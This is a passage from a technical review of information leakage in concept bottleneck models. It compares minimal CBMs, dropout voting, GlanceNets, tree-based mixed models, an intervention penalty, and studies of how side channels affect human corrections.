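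Corrections become simpler because a person confirms a concept by setting its value to 3, a value used in training the label predictor, so percentiles aren't needed. A concept with several options, such as wing colour, can also have one target for each option, whereas an ordinary CBM treats each colour as a separate yes-or-no question and can give two colours probabilities near 1 at once.

### What the penalty removed

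Almudévar and colleagues tested the model by withholding factors that help determine the label and checking whether the concept values still revealed them. In MPI3D, a set of images of objects on a robotic arm, the label was the object's shape and the missing factor its horizontal position. In Shapes3D, the floor and wall colours were missing. For CIFAR-10, CUB and the AwA2 animals, they used some of the attributes as concepts and withheld the rest. Their score is the share of a missing factor's uncertainty that the values remove once the true concepts are known:

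I(N;Ĉ|C) / H(N),

where N is the missing factor. Each cell gives the average score in per cent, with the label accuracy in brackets.

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 (100.0) | 45.5 (100.0) | 19.8 (72.1) | 3.8 (77.4) | 1.5 (91.6) |
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1 (99.9) | 18.1 (100.0) | 18.5 (73.8) | 3.8 (77.6) | 1.4 (91.1) |
| Stochastic CBM | 24.3 (24.2) | 21.8 (29.7) | 18.3 (62.3) | 3.6 (73.5) | 1.2 (91.8) |
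| Minimal, low γ | 10.7 (92.7) | 2.5 (100.0) | 18.0 (72.4) | 3.4 (78.3) | 1.0 (90.6) |
| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7 (46.0) | 0.2 (32.2) | 18.1 (70.8) | 2.8 (77.4) | 0.9 (90.1) |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0 (24.9) | 0.0 (30.1) | 17.6 (70.5) | 2.4 (73.5) | 0.7 (88.7) |

On the two synthetic datasets, the strongest penalty removed all measurable information about the missing factors. Label accuracy fell to about that of the stochastic model, whose label predictor receives only binary values, so the named concepts probably don't support much higher accuracy. The stochastic model's high scores were measured on its values before they become binary, so they don't describe what its label predictor receives.

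The results on real photographs are less encouraging. The score fell only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.8% to 2.4% on the birds, with standard deviations of about one percentage point. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for varied images. They also used much smaller penalties on the photographs, with γ between 0.05 and 0.5, compared with 1 to 5 on the synthetic data.

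The score can also miss leakage. On Shapes3D with low γ it was 2.5%, yet the model predicted every label correctly, although the concepts alone seem to allow only about 30% accuracy. Nearly all the label information missing from the concepts must have leaked. The score treats the floor colour and the wall colour separately, and a value that encodes the label may reveal little about either. This result also conflicts with the bound, since γ was already 1. Perhaps training didn't find the best solution, or the penalty had less weight in the code than in the formula, for instance because the code averages over concepts instead of summing.

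The penalty worked at every strength for factors unrelated to the label. An ordinary CBM's values removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about vertical position in MPI3D and 20.6% of that about orientation in Shapes3D, and the penalty reduced both to zero. Because this information doesn't help lower the label loss, the model can discard it without hurting label prediction. Average concept accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point, even at high γ.

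The comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to the penalty, because the minimal model also has noise in its values, unlike the ordinary CBM. Noise alone limits how much information a value can carry. A version with noise and γ = 0 would separate the two effects.

Correcting CIFAR-10 and bird concepts helped the minimal model more than any other model when γ was low or medium, especially when people corrected only some of the concepts. The ordinary CBM sometimes got worse as people corrected more concepts. On AwA2, where every model had a low score, all responded to corrections about equally well.

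Developers can't use the score in this table to choose γ, because computing it requires annotations of what is missing. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using the Oracle Impurity Score instead. Its rank correlation with their score was between 0.66 and 0.90 on the five datasets. The impurity score doesn't use the label either, so it could miss the kind of leakage that occurred on Shapes3D.

### Averaging votes instead of probabilities

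In the dropout method of Lockhart and colleagues, a concept's soft value is the share of T dropout runs that vote "present":

ĉ = (1/T) Σ 1[g_t(x) > 0.5],

where g_t(x) is the probability in run t and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds. The order of the two operations matters. Averaging the probabilities without a threshold left most of the leakage in place, as the label accuracies show.

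| Dataset | Average of binary votes | Average of probabilities | Soft, no dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters, uninformative concept | 49.7% | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| Clusters where the concept never occurs | 48.7% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit parity, two digits missing | 50.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% |
| Digit parity, all digits | 59.8% | 62.7% | 64.2% |

The votes hide the distance to the decision surface only for inputs that lie far from it. Suppose dropout makes a logit vary with a standard deviation of 1. Inputs with average logits of 4 and 8 then get a "present" vote almost every time, so the label predictor can't distinguish them. Inputs with average logits of 0.5 and 1 get "present" votes about 69% and 84% of the time, and these shares reveal the distance much as probabilities do. A model that is uncertain about many concepts would therefore leak more than these results suggest.

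On the digits, the votes were no more useful than ordinary binary concepts. Keeping uncertainty helped only on clusters that Lockhart and colleagues had designed to require it.

### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

GlanceNets, the models of Marconato and colleagues, combine a generative model with a test for unfamiliar inputs. An encoder turns the image into a set of values z, some of which stand for named concepts. A decoder has to reconstruct the image from all of them, while a linear label predictor receives only the named ones, z_J. Training maximises

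E[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z_J)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|y)) − γΩ.

The first two terms reward good reconstructions and good label predictions. The KL term keeps the values for each class close to a normal distribution around a typical point for that class, and Ω is the concept loss. The aim is alignment, which means that each named value should depend on only one property of the scene and rise or fall steadily with it. The unnamed values can hold the other information the decoder needs to reconstruct the image, so the named values don't have to.

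At test time, the model rejects an input if its values lie too far from every class's typical point or if the decoder reconstructs it badly. Marconato and colleagues set these limits so that 95% of the training images pass.

To test for leakage, they trained the concept part on fours and fives and then tried to predict the parity of the other digits from its two values. They measured leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so random guessing scores 0% and perfect prediction scores 100%. In a second test, on the dSprites dataset of simple shapes, the label depended on a shape's position, which had hardly varied during training.

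| Model | Digits | dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without refusals | 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | 2% | Close to 0 |

Without refusals, the generative model leaked at least as much as an ordinary CBM. The improvement comes from the refusals, and partly from how they were scored. The model refused about 85% of the digits, and the researchers replaced each refusal with a random label. Refusing 85% of the images at random would alone have reduced a score of 30% to 4.5%. Refusing is sensible for a digit the model has never seen, but it does not change the values. It also does not remove a code for cats and dogs, where every input is familiar.

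A later paper, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), credits the alignment itself with avoiding leakage, but the middle row of the table contradicts this. The paper also names the number of concept annotations that GlanceNets need as a drawback. On familiar images, GlanceNets were better aligned than ordinary CBMs in 13 of 15 comparisons across three datasets and five amounts of annotation, and their label accuracy was comparable in 14.

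### Soft values at the leaves of a decision tree

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo accept some leakage but confine it to places where a person can inspect it. Their Mixed Concept Bottleneck Model (also abbreviated MCBM, like the minimal one) predicts with the same trees that they use to measure leakage. A main tree uses binary concepts, and at some of its leaves a smaller tree also uses concept probabilities. Both trees have the same minimum group size, so the extra split can't come merely from allowing smaller groups. Deleting the smaller tree removes its leakage and restores the main tree's prediction from binary concepts.

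One leaf of the bird tree contained two species, the red-bellied and the red-headed woodpecker, which have the same values for the available concepts. The smaller tree separated them by whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo consider this rule reasonable because the red-headed woodpecker has a plain white breast, while the red-bellied one often has orange dots. Readers can judge the rule for themselves, which they couldn't do if the difference were spread over the weights of a linear label predictor.

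The table compares label accuracies when all the models use decision trees. The digit task uses shape measurements such as length and width as concepts. The hospital task is to predict whether a patient in intensive care survives.

| Tree receives | Digits | CUB, 45 attributes | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary concepts only | 47.2% | 46.5% | 81.7% |
| Soft values at leaves, sequential | 49.6% | 47.4% | 82.1% |
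| Soft values everywhere, sequential | 48.4% | 55.6% | 83.1% |
| Soft values at leaves, joint (λ = 0.1) | 83.2% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

On the bird data, unrestricted soft values add nine percentage points. The sequential version recovered only about one of these points, while the joint version recovered all of them. On the digits, the joint version gained 36 points over binary concepts. So restricting soft values to the leaves controls where leakage can occur, but not how much occurs.

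The hospital results also show that a visible rule may not be sensible. With groups of at least 150 patients, the tree predicted survival more confidently when the model was over 80% sure that a patient's kidney function was moderately impaired. With groups of at least 70, a second binary concept replaced that rule. With groups of 30, the tree rated patients whose kidneys were almost certainly in a severe condition as more likely to survive. Ragkousis and Parbhoo attribute this to noisy annotations, though small groups also produce patterns by chance. Smaller groups also make the tree harder to read. On the digits, reducing the minimum group size from 150 to 5 increased the tree from 147 nodes to 2,455.

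### Cost and evidence compared

The accuracy costs below are relative to the soft model in each method's own tests, so they aren't comparable from row to row.

| Method | What it restricts | Accuracy cost | Evidence of reduced leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept whitening | Correlation between outputs | Unclear | Every output still predicted every concept |
| Residual disentangling | Overlap between concepts and side channel | Likely if the concepts are uninformative | Swaps can test reliance on each part, but not what it contains |
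| Auxiliary losses | Similarity between examples' features | None; 4 points gained on birds | None from the accuracy gains |
| Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model | Information in each value beyond its concept | 4 points on birds, 75 on MPI3D at high γ | Strong on synthetic images, weak on photographs |
| Dropout with binary votes | Distance to the decision surface | 17 points on parity with missing digits, all of it leakage | Accuracy fell to chance where it should |
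| GlanceNets | Which inputs get an answer | Little on familiar images | Fell from 28% to 2%, mostly through refusals |
| Mixed Concept Bottleneck Model | Where soft values can affect the label | 8 points on birds for the sequential version | None possible outside the extended leaves |

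## Whether some leakage is useful

Most methods that block leakage also lower label accuracy somewhat. In his 2026 position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this loss is often too large to justify, because real concept sets are usually incomplete. Annotating many concepts for every training example is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept that a later task will need. Lists generated by a language model don't solve this, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. With an incomplete concept set, a model has to leak the missing information to be accurate.

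He accepts that leakage can do harm, but he claims that one kind, which he calls benign leakage, can make a model more accurate without spoiling corrections.

### Sufficiency and localization

Benign leakage requires each concept's representation to have two parts. A correction changes the first part, C̄ᵢ, but not the second, the residual Rᵢ. In a model with a side channel, C̄ᵢ is the value of the named concept, and the extra units are a residual that all the concepts share.

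Write R for all the residuals together. The first condition, sufficiency, is that the residuals hold all the label information that the input contains and the true concepts lack:

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).

The second condition, localization, is that what concept i contributes to the label sits in the part that a person can correct:

I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ),

where −i stands for all the concepts except i. Suppose the extra units held a second copy of "black wings". C̄ᵢ would then add nothing to them, so the left-hand side would be zero, and a label predictor that used the copy could ignore a correction.

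As written, the second condition also rejects some models that have nothing wrong with them. If the majority example names only two of its three concepts, the ideal side channel carries exactly the third. The first concept adds 0.5 bits about the label when the other two are known, but only 0.31 bits when only the second is known. The two sides of the condition differ because only the left side is conditioned on the residual. Conditioning both sides on it would fix this.

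### A penalty on errors after full correction

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty to the joint loss, with weight λ_int:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

Here g(x | C := c) is the label predictor's input when every concept is set to its true value, though any extra units still depend on the image. The penalty is therefore the label loss that remains after a person has corrected every concept.

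His proof that the penalty leads to sufficiency is short. If the label loss is cross-entropy, the best possible label predictor has an expected loss of

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so training can lower this loss only by raising I(Y;R|C), which cannot exceed I(Y;X|C). The proof assumes that the label predictor can represent the best rule, which is doubtful for the linear predictors in his experiments. It also assumes that a corrected bottleneck consists of exactly C and R, and therefore that the concepts and residual are already separate.

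In an ordinary CBM with one value per concept, the penalty is the same loss that trains an independent label predictor, so he describes independent training as the limit of a very large λ_int. The limit is different with a side channel, because the label predictor then learns from both the true concepts and the extra units, as in the residual models of Zabounidis and colleagues.

CEM training already approximates the penalty by replacing each predicted concept with its true value in a random 25% of cases. Adding the penalty itself to a CEM lengthened training by only about 10%.

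### Results with 22 bird attributes

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the penalty on the CUB bird dataset, using 22 attributes from 7 of the 28 attribute groups. His main example is a CBM with a linear label predictor and 500 extra units beside the 22 named ones. He compared it with an independently trained CBM that has no extra units. For each species, he also counted how many of their five most heavily weighted units the two models share.

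| Model | Label accuracy | Concept AUC | Shared top-five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47.61% | 93.90% | 4.45 (with a second seed) |
| 500 extra units, with penalty | 73.31% | 93.65% | 4.31 |
| 500 extra units, no penalty | – | – | 2.01 |

The model with the penalty was almost 26 percentage points more accurate and predicted the attributes about equally well. Although it had 522 units, its most important ones were nearly the same as the independent model's. Correcting attributes raised the accuracy of the model with extra units only when the penalty was used. As corrections accumulated, its accuracy passed the level that the independent model reached with all 22 attributes corrected.

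The penalty had similar effects on four other tasks, including CIFAR-10 with generated concepts and the AwA2 animals with nine attributes. SUN is a set of scene photographs with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class. For this dataset, he also switched off 75% of the extra units at random during training to keep them from memorising the images.

On AwA2, an ordinary joint CBM trained with the penalty started out more accurate than the independent model, but its accuracy fell as people supplied true concepts. Each correction overwrote the only number in which the model could store extra information. The penalty therefore needs an architecture in which that information survives a correction.

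In a further experiment, he removed the concept loss. He picked 22 units in the second-to-last layer of an otherwise ordinary network and set them to the true attribute values only when computing the penalty. Nothing explicitly trained these units to predict the attributes, but setting them to the true values at test time raised label accuracy. Without this intervention, the units predicted their attributes with an average AUC of 80.79%.

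He explains this by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions before complex ones. If the label predictor takes concept i from the unit that corrections change, the rest of the network only has to encode information the concepts lack. Otherwise, the network has to encode the concept a second time. He expects training to find the first solution because it is simpler.

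This is a hypothesis, and none of his experiments varies how simple the competing solutions are. The penalty alone may explain the results. It trains the label predictor on true attributes, so the label predictor learns, for example, that a 1 in the third unit is evidence for a crow. The network can then lower the ordinary label loss by raising that unit in photographs of crows. Since all crows have the same annotated attributes, raising the unit for the right species is nearly the same as predicting the attribute.

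The AUC of 80.79% does not measure localization either. It shows that a unit predicts its attribute, but other units could also hold the same information. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the mutual information in the localization condition is probably intractable to estimate for large representations, so all his evidence for localization is indirect.

### How much the extra units decide

The comparison with the independent model overstates how much accuracy a model must lose to avoid leakage, because the independent model's low accuracy probably comes not only from missing concepts but also from wrongly predicted attributes and a linear label predictor.

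*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) points out that a linear label predictor benefits from a side channel even when the concept set is complete. For example, suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. Two extra units can encode "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and a linear rule can combine them. Some of the 26 points could come from such combinations of named attributes, in which case a more flexible label predictor could recover those points without a side channel.

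The overlap in top weights is weak evidence that the model reasons like one without leakage. The penalty trains the label predictor on true attributes, as independent training does, so the weights on the attributes should be similar. The overlap also leaves out the combined effect of many small weights. Suppose the score for a species gives five concepts a weight of 1 each and all 500 extra units a weight of 0.1 each, so the top five weights all belong to concepts. Suppose also that each concept is present half the time, each extra unit has a standard deviation of 1, and the concepts and extra units are all independent. The concepts then contribute a standard deviation of 0.5 × √5 ≈ 1.1 to the score and the extra units contribute 0.1 × √500 ≈ 2.2, so the extra units would influence the prediction about twice as much as the concepts.

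A more direct test is to disable the side channel. Debot and Marra replace it with a value that is the same for every input and count how many predictions stay the same. They call this share the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS):

SIS = P(prediction with side channel = prediction without it).

The experiments tested several models on celebrity faces and on adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on digit addition with flexible label predictors, where the concepts give the two digits and the side channel is unnecessary. A training penalty on the difference between the two predictions raised the scores and made corrections more effective. In a linear model that predicted whether a celebrity looks young, many of the largest weights belonged to extra units. With the penalty, the largest weights moved to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell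 only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

This test is needed even when corrections give good results because, as Debot and Marra note, a model can respond strongly to its concepts while its side channel carries a lot of label information. Espinosa Zarlenga reports no comparable test for his model with 500 extra units, so the share of its predictions that depends on those units is unknown.

### Explaining the label and explaining the prediction

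The main argument against leakage is that it stops a person from learning why the model made a prediction by looking at the concepts. Suppose a birder sees 22 attribute values, all correct, and the model predicts "fish crow". An American crow has the same 22 values, so the extra units must have distinguished the two. She cannot tell whether they responded to the shape of the bill, the beach in the background or a watermark on the photograph. If the prediction is wrong, she has no attribute to correct. The concepts look like the reasons for the prediction, and nothing in the display warns her that they are not enough to determine it.

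Koh and colleagues defined the original model so that its prediction depends on the input only through the bottleneck, which made the concepts an explanation of the prediction. Almudévar and colleagues argue that a drop in label accuracy should not count against a model if its concept predictions are as good as before, because the drop means that the model relies less on information outside the concepts.

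Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete concept set. He adds that partial explanations are still useful, since experts also give them. He sees no reason to prefer the less accurate of two models that explain equally little. He also cites user studies in which people put accuracy above interpretability.

The first part of this reply confuses two things that concepts might explain. An incomplete concept set cannot fully explain the label, meaning which species the bird really is. It can still fully explain the model's prediction. If the label predictor receives only binary concepts, then

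H(Ŷ|Ĉ) = 0

however incomplete the set is, where Ŷ is the predicted label. Such a model may call every American crow a fish crow, but the birder can see from the 22 values and their weights why it does so, and that it has no means of telling the two apart. With a side channel, H(Ŷ|Ĉ) is generally above zero, and she can't see this even for predictions that are right. The two models therefore don't explain equally little.

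An ordinary soft CBM lies between these cases. The birder can recompute its prediction from the exact probabilities shown, but a difference between 0.95 and 0.85 may reflect something other than the attribute.

His reply is stronger as a point about usefulness, which depends on what the model is for as well as how accurate it is. Someone sorting thousands of wildlife photographs may well prefer the more accurate model and treat the attributes as a partial check. A doctor who has to justify a diagnosis may prefer a model that is wrong more often if she can inspect every reason for its predictions.

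Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that claims about lost interpretability can't be falsified unless the people making them define interpretability. He evaluates his own model with common proxies (concept AUC, the response to corrections and the label predictor's weights) and finds no loss. But none of these measures whether the concepts determine the prediction, as the SIS does. A low SIS would support the claim that a leaky model is less interpretable in this sense.

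The two camps disagree less about design than about principle. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that future work could add an unnamed variable for the missing information, so that the named values can stay strict. This is close to a side channel with benign leakage. It would protect the meaning of each named value, but the birder would still need to know how often the unnamed variable determines the predicted species.

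He leaves aside one group of objections, including the danger that leaked information misleads a model on unusual inputs. He considers this concern legitimate but not specific to concept-based models. However, his earlier work on leakage poisoning found that a side channel can ruin corrections on noisy images, while corrections still work in an ordinary CBM.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

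Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later examined whether benign leakage makes corrections safe. Their results support Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty when a person corrects every concept. They also show that his two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections and that the penalty gives little protection when a person corrects only some concepts.

They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

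η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

where R(S) is the average label loss after the correction, with the side channel unchanged, and R(∅) is the loss without any correction. Partial harm occurs when S contains some of the concepts, and endpoint harm when it contains all of them.

They prove that harm can be arbitrarily large when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. In their construction, with example numbers filled in, a named concept C and an unnamed concept U are independent fair coin flips (0 or 1), and the label is C + 10U. The model predicts C wrongly 1% of the time. Its side channel records whether U differs from the *predicted* value of C, rather than U itself. The label predictor works out U from the predicted C and the side channel, then computes the label.

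Suppose C is 1 and U is 0, but the model predicts 0 for C. The side channel records "no difference", so the label predictor infers that U is 0 and outputs 0. The correct label is 1, so the error is 1. A person then corrects the concept to 1. The side channel still records "no difference", so the label predictor infers that U is 1 and outputs 11, which raises the error to 10. Over all cases, the correction raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, even though the side channel falls only 0.08 bits short of sufficiency. Replacing the 10 with a larger number can make the harm arbitrarily large.

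The theorem has a limited scope. Its example depends on a numerical label, because the model is wrong in 1% of cases both before and after the correction and only the size of the errors grows. A side channel that held U would make every necessary correction helpful. It would meet sufficiency exactly but miss localization by the same 0.08 bits, so the two conditions don't separate the harmful design from the harmless one. The penalty does separate them, because the loss after full correction is zero when the side channel holds U. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to the definition of benign leakage than to the training method. Espinosa Zarlenga had himself written that the representation alone can't guarantee useful corrections.

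The penalty's own weakness is that it covers only the state in which every concept is correct. With dozens or hundreds of concepts, people will usually correct a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second penalty:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))],

where ℓ(S) is the label loss on one example after correcting the concepts in S. The term is positive only if correcting one more concept, i, makes the loss worse. Training draws S and i at random. The second penalty adjusts the extra units and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, so the model can't lower it by distorting those predictions.

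The first experiment used 10,500 models trained on synthetic data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 unnamed ones, and tested all 120 orders in which a person could correct the named concepts. With neither penalty, 84% of the orders were harmful at some point. With the first penalty, correcting all five concepts helped on average, but correcting only some of them could still do harm. Adding the second penalty reduced the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%.

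The experiments on CUB birds used 80 different sets of 50 attributes, models with 32 extra units and 512 random orders of correction. With the first penalty, the average harm of correcting every concept fell from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so full correction helped slightly. However, 91.2% of the orders still passed through a state that was worse than no correction. With both penalties, that share fell to 51.4%, and the largest partial harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Label accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three versions. Less complete concept sets had more harm, but the association was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in incompleteness went with an increase of 0.19 standard deviations in harmful orders.

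The 91.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any point. Even the largest partial harm, 0.0054, is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species from 0.500 to 0.497. The orders were also random, while a birder would probably start with attributes that look wrong.

The benefits were just as small. After the first penalty, supplying the true values of all 50 attributes improved the loss only as much as raising that probability from 0.500 to 0.501 would. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, the same penalty made corrections clearly useful, possibly because he used class-level attributes, so each correction also supplied information about the species. Verghese and colleagues used the noisier annotations of individual photographs. The first penalty also raised the mean squared error of the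 concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156, a loss of accuracy that his own comparison of AUCs had not suggested.

Low harm is not enough to call leakage benign, because a model that ignored its concepts and predicted everything from the extra units would have zero harm for every possible correction.
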